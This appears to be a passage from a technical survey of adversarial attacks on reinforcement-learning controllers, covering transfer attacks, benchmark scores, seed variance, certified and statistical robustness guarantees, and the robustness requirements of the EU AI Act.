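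We can learn little about the policies from the resilience figures in the first row. If an undisturbed run scores 500, a loss of 491 points means the pole fell after about nine steps, and the attacker chose about seven of those nine actions. Hardly any policy could keep a pole up for long under those conditions, so the result depends mostly on how fast a pole can fall.

With five interventions, the policy has a chance to recover, and the algorithms differ widely. The DQN policy kept the pole up for about 38 steps and the A2C policy for 276. But the DQN policy had a tenth as much training as PPO2 and a fifth as much as A2C. The figures are also the levels at which one attacker's training levelled off, so a better attacker might have closed the gap.

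The attacker also had better information about DQN. A DQN policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and CartPole has only two actions, so forcing the lower-valued one always changes what the policy does. For A2C and PPO2, the researchers had to calculate action values from the critic's estimate of V. The critic may assign the lower value to the action the actor was about to take, in which case forcing that action changes nothing and the attacker wastes an intervention. This could make A2C and PPO2 look more robust than they are.

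### CyberStrike

Bissey and colleagues studied in more detail where a policy is vulnerable and whether an attack on one policy works on another. In their game, CyberStrike, the tested policy plays an intruder with four "hackers" who try to reach a target in a network of eight nodes. Other nodes defend the target, and further nodes defend those. A hacker who attacks a defended node is lost for the rest of the episode. The policy isn't told at the start which nodes defend which, but one of its hackers can eavesdrop on a node to find out without risk. A good policy therefore maps the network, then takes undefended nodes until the target is exposed.

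The policy observes 100 numbers. Of these, 64 record whether one node is known to defend another, one for each pair. The researchers measured the effect of falsifying each number as follows:

1. They ran the frozen policy and recorded 10,000 observations, with 5% random actions so that the records would include unusual situations.
2. For each observation, they used FGSM to change one input at a time, pushing the policy towards an action they had chosen.
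3. If the policy's action changed, they played out the rest of the episode from that moment without further interference.
4. They compared the outcome with that of the original episode, for instance whether the policy won and how many enemy nodes survived.
5. They averaged the differences for each input and each time step and ranked them.

They call this *property impact analysis*. It applies to any controller whose simulator can restart from a chosen moment. For the tank, it would show which sensor to protect and when in a storm a false reading does the most harm.

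One DQN policy was harmed most by changes to the input that records whether node 3 defends node 2. Hiding this link can lead the policy to attack node 2 while it is still defended and lose a hacker. However, changing the input in the first two steps tended to help the policy. The likely reason is that node 3 does defend node 2 in the game's settings, but the policy doesn't know this at the start, so changing the input from "unknown" to "defends" gives it correct information.

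Eight of the ten most damaging inputs describe the network's structure, and Bissey and colleagues conclude that an attacker should concentrate on inputs of this kind. The count is weaker evidence than it seems, because 64 of the 100 inputs describe the structure, so ten picked at random would include eight or more of them about 23% of the time.

The estimated impact of an attack also depends on how it is measured. One measure in the paper subtracts the original outcome from the outcome under attack, and another records only whether the two differ. If a policy wins half its games by luck whether or not anyone interferes, the first measure correctly gives a harmless attack an average impact of zero. The second gives it an impact of 0.5, because two games chosen at random have different outcomes half the time. Evaluators who use the second measure in a game with an element of chance therefore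 have to subtract the rate at which outcomes differ between pairs of undisturbed games.

### Transfer among five policies

Bissey and colleagues then built attacks on each of five policies and tested them on the other four. Three of the policies came from A2C and two from DQN, all with the same hidden layers. Some trained in a game where hacking sometimes fails at random, either from the start or in stages of increasing difficulty, and one DQN policy trained only in a version without randomness.

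Every attack had a target action, which was either to do nothing or to take the action that the source policy took much more often in lost games than in won games. An attack succeeded fully only if the policy chose exactly that action for all four hackers. Each hacker can choose one of eight nodes or none, which gives 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations.

Bissey and colleagues thought attacks might transfer better between policies trained with the same algorithm, but they expected which policy was attacked to matter most. It did, particularly for A2C. Attacks rarely made an A2C policy take the target action, but those built on other policies succeeded about as often as those built on the policy itself. Attacks built on other policies never made a DQN policy take the target action. The researchers conclude that A2C may be more vulnerable than DQN to transferred attacks, at least in this game.

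Their results for attacks built on the tested policy suggest caution about any statement of this kind. One DQN policy took the attacker's target action 45.8% of the time and the other 2.3%, a twentyfold difference within one algorithm. An evaluator who had trained only one of them might have called DQN either easy or nearly impossible to control, depending on which one.

These two policies also had different training programmes, so the difference between them isn't purely a matter of seeds. Habit may also explain part of the difference. A policy that often takes the target action when it is losing may take it under attack simply because it would have done so anyway. None of the study's three measures shows how often a policy takes the target action when it isn't under attack. Habit could also explain why transferred attacks on DQN failed so completely, since their target was often another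 policy's bad habit.

Another problem with the A2C result is that an attack built on a policy's own weights probably uses them poorly if it does no better than a transferred attack. When only one input can be changed, FGSM can only raise or lower it by a fixed amount, so attacks built on two different policies will often be identical.

Other studies did find transfer between DQN policies. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017) trained two DQN networks and found that attacks built on one also affected the other. But both networks learned from the same stored games, so they were more alike than two policies that each learned from their own play. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* reports that attacks transferred better between policies trained with the same algorithm than between policies trained with different algorithms. Attacks built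 on a policy trained with a different algorithm worked nearly as well as attacks built on the tested policy when the attacker changed a few pixels by a large amount instead of all pixels slightly.

### Six policies in 192 configurations

*RoAd-RL* is a software library and benchmark that runs the same attacks on DQN, PPO and SAC in two tasks, landing a small spacecraft (LunarLander) and driving through traffic (Highway). The researchers trained one policy per algorithm and task. They tested each of the six policies under four attack options (FGSM, PGD, JSMA or none). JSMA changes only the few inputs with the most influence. They combined each attack option with eight defence options (seven defences or none), giving 192 configurations. Each configuration ran for 120 episodes at each of five attack budgets from 0 to 0.05, for a total of 115,200 episodes.

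The score is the *normalised area under the return-budget curve*. The evaluator plots the return against the budget, measures the area under the curve, and divides it by the area the policy would have had if its return had stayed at the clean level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy has these returns:

| Budget | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 200 | 200 | 180 | 120 | 40 |

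Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 1.0 + 0.95 + 2.25 + 2.0 = 6.2. The clean area is 200 × 0.05 = 10, so the score is 0.62. However, the policy loses 80% of its return at the largest budget, so an operator who expects an attacker of that strength should look at the end of the curve.

These are the published scores without a defence:

| Task and algorithm | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
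| LunarLander, DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |
| Highway, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SAC's 0.590 under PGD is the lowest score in the table. On LunarLander, SAC looks more robust than DQN under FGSM alone but less robust under PGD. DQN did worse under one-step FGSM than under ten-step PGD, which may mean that PGD got stuck, so DQN's true worst case could be well below 0.793.

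The attackers also had unequal budgets because the benchmark limits changes to the inputs by the L∞ norm for policies that choose from a list of actions, such as DQN, and by the L2 norm for policies with continuous actions, such as SAC. LunarLander has eight inputs, so at the same ε the attacker of the DQN policy could make a change up to √8 ≈ 2.8 times as large in L2 norm. SAC had the lowest score there despite facing the more restricted attacker. Highway has 25 inputs, which raises the factor to 5, so SAC's scores of about 1.00 on Highway may be high only because its attacker was too weak.

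### Scores above 1 and scores of exactly 1

PPO has the highest scores on LunarLander, but they are not evidence of robustness. *RoAd-RL* explains that this policy was hardly better than random, and that small disturbances sometimes improved its flying. The score is the return under attack divided by the clean return, so a policy with a clean return of 10 that happens to earn 14 under attack scores 1.4, although it flies far worse than a good policy that has lost a third of its return.

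PPO's clean return must have been very low, and was probably close to zero, which would make any ratio that divides by it meaningless. Its best average return during training was 122.5, compared with 273.4 for DQN and 286.0 for SAC. With outlier clipping, one of the defences, PPO scored about −16.6. If its clean return had still been 122.5, that score would mean an average of about −2,000 points per episode. With the same defence, DQN scored −0.453 under FGSM, or roughly −120 points if its clean return was close to its best in training.

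The results for PPO on Highway are stranger, with a score of 1.000 in all 21 published combinations of attack and defence. Several of the defences alter every observation, and they changed the scores of the other two Highway policies. A policy whose actions depend on its observations would almost certainly have acted differently at least a few times. The paper doesn't explain the result. Perhaps the policy always takes the same action, or perhaps a software error kept the altered observations from reaching it.

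A tank controller that never opens the valve would also score exactly 1.000, because false readings cannot change what it does. An evaluator who sees this score should count how often the policy takes each action and then feed it random observations. If its behaviour stays the same, the test has not measured its robustness to false readings.

### Defences that do more harm than the attack

Averaging the last three observations raised SAC's score under PGD on LunarLander from 0.590 to 0.752. On Highway, the same defence lowered SAC's score under FGSM from 1.002 to 0.541. FGSM had done no harm there without the defence, so the defence caused the drop, plausibly because averaging gave the policy out-of-date information about nearby cars. The paper's summary nevertheless describes this kind of smoothing as consistently strong.

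The adversarial detector, which replaces any suspicious observation with the last one that didn't look suspicious, did worse. Under FGSM, it lowered DQN's LunarLander score from 0.793 to −2.018 and SAC's Highway score from 1.002 to 0.153. Rounding each input to one of 16 levels reduced DQN's LunarLander score to 0.547. Designers probably wouldn't notice such damage if they tested a defence only on the attacks it is meant to stop, so every report should include the clean return with the defence on.

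The defences that helped may also be less effective than they appear, because none of the attacks in this benchmark was adaptive. The attacker computes its changes from the policy alone, without taking the defence into account.

### How much seeds differ

*RoAd-RL*'s three seeds vary the test episodes, not the training, so its 115,200 episodes measure the six networks fairly precisely but don't show how another network trained the same way would perform.

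Studies that did repeat the training found that seeds matter most for the worst results. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) trained a navigation method for groups of robots with three seeds. The average success rates under attack were 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%, but in the worst test condition they were 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. An evaluator who looked only at the averages would have missed this variation. All three policies did better than an adversarially trained rival on both measures, so the training method made a difference here despite the variation between seeds. However, both methods were designed for robustness, so the result doesn't settle whether ordinary DQN is weaker than ordinary A2C.

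Research outside reinforcement learning suggests that robustness can vary enormously between training seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured the provable robustness of ten networks that differed only in their seed, and found a gap of 83 percentage points between the best and worst. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study of 50 image classifiers, whose ordinary accuracy differed by at most 0.5 points. If policies behave similarly, equal clean returns are no reason to expect equal robustness. The crash rates of Uesato and colleagues' driving agents, which differed more than tenfold, also suggest this.

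Most researchers don't check how much policies vary between training runs. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found that 38 didn't discuss repeated training runs. Only 22 trained several policies and analysed the variation.

### Other differences between the policies

In each of the five comparisons of algorithms under attack, something besides the algorithm also differed:

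| Comparison | Less vulnerable | Policies per algorithm | Another difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* | TRPO and A3C | 1 to 3 per game | The attack on DQN depends on the scale of its values |
| Behzadan and Hsu | A2C, then PPO2 | 1 | Training steps, attacker's information |
| Fujimoto and colleagues | A2C, under constant attack | 1 per game | Clean scores |
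| Bissey and colleagues | DQN, under transferred attacks | 3 A2C, 2 DQN | Training programmes |
| *RoAd-RL* | DQN over SAC on LunarLander | 1 per task | Norms, clean returns |

Differences in clean performance distort comparisons of how much return policies lose under attack, whether the loss is measured in points or as a percentage. Suppose one policy's return falls from 100 to 60 under attack, and another's falls from 60 to 50. The first policy loses more points (40 against 10) and a larger share of its return (40% against 17%), but it still has the higher return under attack. Comparing failure rates using a fixed threshold avoids this problem.

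The scale of the rewards affects how the attack on DQN works. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* converted DQN's values into probabilities, as Lin and colleagues did. Larger rewards make these probabilities more extreme, so the attack concentrates on the second-best action instead of spreading over all the alternatives. This could explain part of DQN's apparent weakness in one game or its apparent strength in another.

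Two papers may also use the same algorithm name, such as "PPO", for rather different programs. Fujimoto and colleagues cite evidence that seemingly minor details of the code may account for most of PPO's usual advantage over TRPO.

### A fair comparison

A comparison that could support a claim about algorithms would need the following:

- At least ten training seeds per algorithm, with the same network size, reward and training programme for all.
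- Equal clean performance. The evaluator can save copies of each policy throughout training and compare copies with the same clean failure rate.
- A separate search for attackers against every single policy, with the same norm, budget, access and computing time.
- A failure property as the score, measured at the end of the episode.
- A test of every attack on every other policy.

Some pairs of algorithms can't be compared under identical conditions. DQN needs discrete actions and SAC needs continuous ones, so they can't control the same valve in the same way. Comparing policies with matched clean performance helps explain why their vulnerability differs, but an operator choosing between two finished controllers should test each as it would be installed.

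The next example uses invented numbers. An evaluator trains four tank controllers with algorithm X and four with algorithm Y. All eight have the same clean failure rate. The table shows the percentage of hours that end in a flood under the strongest attacker found for each policy.

| Algorithm | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 20 | 28 | 60 | 30 |
| Y | 30 | 36 | 44 | 50 | 40 |

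X looks better by ten points. To see whether that could be luck, the evaluator compares it with the spread between seeds. The squared distances of the policies from their own algorithm's mean add up to 1,328 for X and 232 for Y, which gives a variance between seeds of

(1,328 + 232) / 6 = 260.

The mean of four policies should then have a variance of 260/4 = 65 by chance. The variance between the two observed means is (30 − 35)² + (40 − 35)² = 50. This is less than seeds alone would typically produce, so the table contains no evidence that X is better. A study with one policy per algorithm would have favoured X in 12 of the 16 possible pairings and Y in the other four.

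With this much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten points would require about 41 seeds per algorithm. Ten seeds, the default that Fujimoto and colleagues recommend, would be enough for a difference of about 20 points. Andam and colleagues needed 1,382 CPU-hours to search for attackers against one training method on one robot. At that rate, even testing ten seeds for each of two algorithms would take a 64-core machine 18 days.

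Results also vary between attack searches against the same policy, so the evaluator should measure this variation by repeating the whole search against a few of the policies. If its variance is 60, only about 200 of the total variance of 260 reflects real differences between policies.

A large spread between seeds can be useful to an operator, who can install the best policy rather than an average one. The best X controller allows flooding in 12% of attacked hours, compared with 30% for the best Y controller. The operator could train several X controllers, keep the best and test it again with new attackers, since the lowest of several noisy results probably understates that controller's true flooding rate.

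The last part of the design is a *transfer table*, with a row for the policy on which the evaluator built the attack and a column for the policy under attack. This one is also invented, and again shows the percentage of hours with a flood:

| Attack built on | X1 | X2 | Y1 | Y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 40 | 12 | 9 | 30 |
| X2 | 10 | 42 | 8 | 28 |
| Y1 | 9 | 11 | 38 | 33 |
| Y2 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 36 |

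The diagonal shows how vulnerable each policy is to an attacker who knows its weights, and all four are about equally vulnerable. The diagonal figure should be the largest in each column. If it isn't, the search against that policy was too weak. The other figures show what an attacker could do after practising on a different policy. On average, these transferred attacks flood the tank in 10% of hours for the X policies and 20% for the Y policies, but the whole difference comes from Y2. Y1 is no more exposed than the X policies. An evaluator who reported only the averages would call algorithm Y twice as exposed to transferred attacks. With two or three policies per algorithm, as in CyberStrike, one unusual policy can produce such a difference.

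## Proved and statistical guarantees

An attack can show only that a policy's worst case is at least as bad as the result it produced. A *certificate* proves that the worst case is no worse than some limit. Suppose the tank stays free of overflows in 60% of hours under the strongest attack found, and a proof shows that no attacker within the budget can push that share below 25%. The true worst case is then between 25% and 60%. A better attack or a better proof might narrow that range, but until the two bounds meet, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from a weak attack and how much from a loose proof.

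### Interval bounds

The simplest certificates cover a single decision. The evaluator replaces each input with an interval containing every value the attacker could report, then works out the lowest and highest value each neuron could take. If every input can move by up to ε, a weighted sum of the inputs can move by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The activation function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, never reverses the order of two values, so the evaluator only needs to apply it to both ends of the interval. The evaluator repeats this layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the chosen action is above the highest possible score of every other action, no false reading within ε can change the decision.

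For the three-input policy from the section on observation attacks, the method certifies every ε below about 0.057. FGSM starts to succeed at exactly that point, so there is no gap between the certified range and the range where the attack works.

With more layers, the intervals become too wide. Suppose one neuron computes the water level minus 170, another computes the level minus 175, and the controller closes the valve if the first value is higher. The first value is always higher by 5, so no small false reading can change the action. At a level of 180 cm with an error of up to 3 cm, the first neuron's value lies between 7 and 13 and the second's between 2 and 8. The method treats these intervals as independent, so it allows for a first value of 7 and a second of 8 and can't certify the action.

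An exact method has to track which neurons are on and which are off. A network with two layers of 64 ReLU neurons has up to 2^128 combinations. When ε is small, most neurons can't switch, so the software can ignore most of these combinations, but the computation grows quickly as the network or ε gets larger.

A certificate of this kind also doesn't show that the action is good. A controller that never opens the valve would pass at every ε. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) similarly object that an earlier method for DQN essentially guarantees only that the network's own estimate of Q stays stable, when that estimate may be wrong to begin with.

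### Why certifying each step is not enough

If no permitted false reading can change the first action, the tank reaches the same second state as it would without an attack. The same reasoning applies at each later state, so a certificate at every state of an episode guarantees that episode's return.

But a single missing certificate removes the guarantee for the rest of the run. Once the attacker can change one action, the tank may enter states that the undisturbed run never visited, and the remaining certificates don't apply to those states. If 99.9% of the states in an hour have a certificate, an average of 3.6 of the 3,600 decisions are open to attack. If the gaps occur independently, only 2.7% of hours have no gaps.

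The evaluator could follow both possible futures from each uncertified decision, but the number of futures can double with each one. According to Kumar and colleagues, a failed guarantee at one step makes the bound on total reward either uninformative or impractical to compute. They add that earlier certificates, which guarantee that an action stays unchanged, can't be applied to continuous actions. For example, a valve setting of 37.2% will nearly always change slightly when the sensor reading does.

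Even a complete chain of certificates covers only one run. A different inflow takes the system through different states, so the evaluator needs either certificates for many starting conditions or a method that covers whole episodes directly.

### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* adds random noise to many copies of the observation. The smoothed policy takes the action that the original policy chooses most often across those copies. A small error in the observation changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the frequency of each action can't change much either. If the most frequent action has a large enough lead, it stays the most frequent.

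Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the exact limit for image classifiers in 2019. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. If the policy has two actions and chooses "close" for at least a share p of the noisy copies, then no change with an L2 size below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can make "open" the more frequent choice. With noise of 0.1 and a p of 90%, the radius is 0.1 × 1.28 ≈ 0.128. At that distance, the share of copies that lead to "close" could have fallen from 90% to 50%.

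The evaluator only sees a sample, so the 90% has to be a lower bound. To claim it with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs about 917 votes for "close" out of 1,000 noisy copies, which requires running the network 1,000 times for one decision.

### An attacker who learns from the noise

The 2019 result doesn't apply directly to a policy that acts many times. Suppose the attacker lowers one level reading and the valve closes anyway. The attacker can infer that the noise probably pushed the reading back up, and can choose the next false reading accordingly. The proof requires the sequence of readings to follow a bell curve shifted by a fixed amount, but it no longer does, because the second change depends on the noise in the first observation.

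Kumar and colleagues found a proof that allows for such an attacker. Their policy adds one fresh draw of noise to each observation and acts on it, so it needs hardly any extra computation. The attacker has an L2 budget B for all the changes in an episode together, and may spend it at any steps. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. For any attacker who makes random choices, there is one with a fixed rule who does at least as much damage.
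2. Starting from the end of the episode, replace the last two changes with a single change of the same combined size. Because the noise is equally spread in every direction, only the size of a change matters in the worst case, not its direction.
3. Repeat until one change of size B to the first observation remains. This is a fixed shift of a bell curve, which the standard theory can handle.

If the smoothed policy succeeds in at least a share p of undisturbed episodes, it therefore succeeds in at least

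Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

of the episodes under attack. "Success" can be any yes-or-no property of an episode, such as the absence of an overflow. The formula gives these guarantees:

| Success without attack | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 61% | 24% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 99.94% | 99.7% | 96% |

In the last row, an attacker with B = σ could raise the overflow rate from one hour in 10,000 to about one in 300. By the rule of three, the evaluator would need about 30,000 hours without an overflow to support the 99.99% figure.

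A budget for the whole episode is hard to reconcile with the tank's specification, which allows 60 false readings an hour of up to 2 cm each. Their combined size is 2 × √60 ≈ 15.5 cm. Guaranteeing 91% success would require the noise to have a standard deviation of 15.5 cm and the smoothed controller to still succeed in 99% of undisturbed hours. A controller that starts to close the valve 21 cm below the brim could hardly achieve that. It could average many noisy readings, but then it would react late.

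Kumar and colleagues ran into this problem with Pong. They certified a version that ends after one point, usually about 100 steps, but found that the certificates did not scale to the full game. They also constructed a one-step game in which an attacker reaches the bound exactly, so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions about the policy or its environment.

### Certified returns since 2021

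Kumar and colleagues bound the average return, rather than a success rate, by applying the formula to every possible score threshold and combining the results. They ran 10,000 episodes per task, and their bounds hold with 95% confidence. In CartPole and one-round Pong, the smoothed policy's certified return, which holds against every attacker within the budget, was higher than an ordinary policy's return under one practical attack. They don't report such a result for the other two tasks, Freeway and Mountain Car.

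When attacked, the smoothed policies did significantly better than the certificates guaranteed. The paper leaves open whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak, and notes that smoothed policies are difficult to attack in practice.

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies both individual actions and returns. To certify actions, it smooths the action values of a policy such as DQN at each step of a run. To certify returns, it either smooths the whole episode, much as Kumar and colleagues do, or smooths each step and then searches adaptively for a tighter bound. Wu, Li and colleagues used it to compare existing robust training methods on two Atari games, a motorway task and CartPole. Certificates are useful for such comparisons because a ranking by certified return doesn't depend on how well somebody tuned the attacks, though it may depend on how well each policy tolerates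 noise.

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaced bounds derived from score thresholds with an optimisation that bounds the mean return directly. GS, Ravi and colleagues still describe its bounds as state of the art in *CORE-RL*, a preprint dated October 2026. That is one remark in a review of related work, but it suggests that certified returns have not advanced much in three years. They add that a bound on the reward does not bound the probability of both finishing the task and staying within the safety limits.

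### Checking every possible episode

A computer can examine every possible episode of a small enough system. *Model checking* lists all the states and the transitions between them, including those an attacker could cause, and searches for a path that ends in failure. If the tank has 200 water levels, 50 inflow rates and 100 valve positions, it has a million states, which an ordinary computer can handle. But dividing each of Hopper's 11 sensor readings into only ten steps gives 100 billion combinations, and Walker2d's 17 readings give a million times as many. The result applies only to the rounded version of the system, so the evaluator still has to show that rounding hides no failure.

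*Reachability analysis* computes sets that contain every state the system could reach. It starts with all permitted starting states, uses interval bounds or a tighter method to bound the actions the policy might take, and computes a set containing every possible next state. It then repeats this for each later step. For example, if a policy controls the level in a tank and none of the sets computed for an hour of operation includes a level at the brim, the tank can't overflow during that hour.

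Each set is slightly too large, and the excess can build up. If every step made the set 1% too wide, it would be 2.7 times too wide after 100 steps and more than 10^15 times too wide after 3,600. A controller that pulls the level back towards the middle shrinks the sets again. The method therefore works best on short episodes and on stable systems with few variables.

A *barrier certificate* removes the need to follow the episode step by step. It is a function of the state that is negative at the start and positive wherever the system has failed, together with a proof that the policy never takes the system from a state where the function is negative to one where it is positive. Such a function is hard to find. GS and colleagues describe a 2024 compromise by Singh and Easwaran, who build the function from samples and bound the probability of an unsafe transition instead of ruling one out.

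All these methods need a mathematical model of the environment, and most also need the policy's weights. A supplier that wants to protect its work may provide only a compiled program or a remote service.

### CORE-RL: sampling a black-box policy

CORE-RL is a procedure for accepting or rejecting such a policy from its behaviour alone. For each noise setting, the evaluator runs 10,000 independent simulated episodes and counts the failures. An episode fails if the policy doesn't complete the task or if its total safety cost exceeds a limit. The standard Clopper–Pearson formula then gives an upper bound on the true failure rate, and the policy passes at that setting if the bound is at most 5%. The settings at which it passes form its operating domain. The bounds for all the settings in one test hold together with 90% confidence, which requires about 98.9% confidence for each bound when there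 are nine settings.

GS and colleagues tested policies on three simulated robots. The policies came from the algorithms PPO, TRPO and a Lagrangian version of each, which learns how heavily to penalise safety violations. Without noise, only TRPO-Lagrangian passed, and only on two of the robots. On the Ant robot, plain TRPO failed the task in 1.5% of episodes but broke the safety limit in 99.8%.

With random noise of 0.05 in its observations, the TRPO policy for Ant never broke the safety limit, but it failed the task in 94% of episodes. Counting only safety violations would have made noise appear to eliminate the policy's failures, so it was important to count task failures as well.

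The 90% confidence level accounts only for sampling error. It doesn't cover simulator errors, untested settings or a retrained policy. GS and colleagues trained one policy per algorithm and task, so the results don't generalize to the algorithms either.

Small differences near the pass mark also produced an odd operating domain. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy for a simulated car failed the test without noise, with a failure rate of 4.60% and an upper bound of 5.10%, but passed when its commands took effect five steps late, with a rate of 4.20% and a bound of 4.70%. The delay probably doesn't make the car safer. The rates are close enough for chance to explain the difference, and the pass mark lies between the bounds.

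The definition of failure affected the verdict far more than the statistics did. For TRPO-Lagrangian on Ant, the upper bound averaged 3.2% over one set of nine disturbances when the limit on safety cost was 100, but 80% when the limit was 25, the value used in training. A pass mark of 5% is also generous for anything dangerous, since a policy could pass while letting the tank overflow in one hour out of 20.

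CORE-RL's guarantee on the average reward is much weaker. In one navigation task, the policy earned 21.7 points on average, but the guaranteed minimum for that average was −278. The formula depends on the range of possible rewards, about 20,000 points, so even 10,000 episodes leave a margin of 300 points.

### DEPLOY-RL: deploy, reject or abstain

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, add the option to make no decision. Their method gives one of three answers for a trained policy: deploy it, don't deploy it, or abstain and leave a conventional controller in charge. It has three stages:

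1. Search for the stress conditions, such as sensor noise and delays, under which the policy is on the edge of failing. The search favours conditions that are likely in service, according to a written *deployment contract*.
2. Feed a summary of the search to a small network, the certifier, which predicts the risk that the policy is unsafe. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of scenarios drawn from the contract.
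3. Run the certifier on 500 other policies whose failure rates are already known, and measure how far it underestimates the risk. Add a margin large enough to cover 90% of these errors.

The answer is "deploy" if the predicted risk plus the margin is at most 5%, and "don't deploy" if the predicted risk alone is above 5%. Otherwise the method abstains.

Jang and colleagues prove that the chance of their method deploying an unsafe policy is at most 10%. The guarantee applies to the procedure over many policies, not to the one under test. If only 8% of candidates are unsafe, a rule that deploys everything meets it. If the method deploys only 20% of candidates, up to half of those could be unsafe without violating the guarantee.

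The proof also assumes that the new policy comes from the same source as the 500 others, which Jang and colleagues produced by varying the training settings and seeds. An operator who trains 20 controllers and submits the best one violates this assumption, and the paper lists such selection as invalidating the guarantee.

The measured results are better than the guarantee. In simulations of a papermaking plant and of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant, the method reached a definite answer for 88.6% of policies. Of the policies it deployed, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the alternative that the paper highlights. The lead was smaller when every method was adjusted to decide 85% of cases, with 4.8% unsafe deployments for the method and 7.2% for the best alternative. Without the option to abstain, the method's share of unsafe deployments rose to 16.4%.

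The result depends heavily on conditions matching the contract. The share of unsafe deployments rose to 7.2% when conditions differed from the contract by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. Abstaining also carries risk. Robust model predictive control, the type of controller used as the fallback, had an 11.2% rate on the same measure, although the fallback version keeps a wider margin from its limits.

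### Sampled noise and deliberate attacks

Both procedures draw their test conditions at random or judge the policy on randomly drawn conditions. An attacker can reproduce any failure found this way by imitating the noise, but a policy that passes random tests may still fail under attack. At an ε of 0.06, for example, the three-input policy would change its action about once in 10,000 random tests. That result gives an upper bound of about 0.05%, at 95% confidence, on the probability that random noise changes the action, yet an attacker limited to the same ε succeeds every time.

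CORE-RL does include a disturbance that GS and colleagues call adversarial, with a limit on the change to each input. The table compares it with random noise for the three TRPO-Lagrangian policies. The figures are failure rates when only the observations are disturbed:

| Robot | No noise | Random, up to 0.05 | "Adversarial", up to 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.8% | 91.2% | 3.1% |
| Car | 4.6% | 56.2% | 4.7% |
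| Point | 2.9% | 25.2% | 2.9% |

If the units were the same, an attacker allowed 0.06 could do at least as much harm as random noise of 0.05. But the random noise is scaled to the range of each input, and the adversarial noise may not be. The description of the attack also gives its limits but no objective, so the attack may not search for harmful changes. Either way, these passes are not evidence of robustness to a competent attacker.

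Policy smoothing also relies on sampled noise, but its guarantee holds against an attacker because the noise stays on after deployment. In CORE-RL, the evaluator adds noise for the test, and the operator then runs the policy without it. If the operator kept Gaussian noise of the tested size on, Kumar and colleagues' formula would turn the measured failure rate into a guarantee. A policy that just passed, with a 5% failure rate under such noise, would succeed in at least 74% of episodes against an attacker with B = σ. However, none of the policies in CORE-RL came close to passing with Gaussian noise in their observations. The best failed in 26% of episodes at the lower noise level.

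The guarantee also holds only if the noise is added after the last point the attacker can reach. An attacker who can overwrite the level reading after the noise is added can cancel the noise.

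## What laws and technical standards now require

None of the laws described here specifies how strong an attack a learned controller must withstand. Some mention attacks without setting a threshold, and others set thresholds for tests that don't involve an attacker. I compare the texts by whether they are binding, name adversarial testing, set a numerical threshold, and address sequential decisions, in which each action changes the situation the policy faces next.

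A technical standard is normally voluntary, although a regulator or a customer can make it hard to avoid.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on suppliers of "high-risk" systems. *Article 15* requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those caused by interactions with people or other systems, and must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, suppliers must also take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model fail.

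An observation attack clearly falls under this wording. An adversarial policy probably does too, since the blocker that collapsed in front of the simulated runner produced an input that made the runner fail. The duty to be resilient in dealings with people and other systems would still apply even if a supplier objected that a pedestrian or another driver isn't an "unauthorised third party" because they need no authorisation to be on the road.

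The article requires measures against attacks but doesn't prescribe a particular test. Articles 9 and 13 of the Act come closer to requiring one. Article 9 requires suppliers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand, and Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the supplier tested. Every high-risk system should therefore have a threshold, but the supplier chooses it.

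Article 15 barely addresses sequential decisions. It covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, but only for systems that keep learning after they go on sale, and only with respect to biased outputs. This provision doesn't cover a tank controller that no longer learns, even though the controller's outputs also influence its later inputs.

### Which systems, and from when

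These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Annex III includes critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes in its summary of the change. A policy that controls voltage on a power grid could therefore be high-risk, and so could the tank controller if the tank is part of a public water supply. Either policy would be high-risk only if it were a *safety component*, which the 2026 regulation defines as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. Software used solely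 for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or convenience doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

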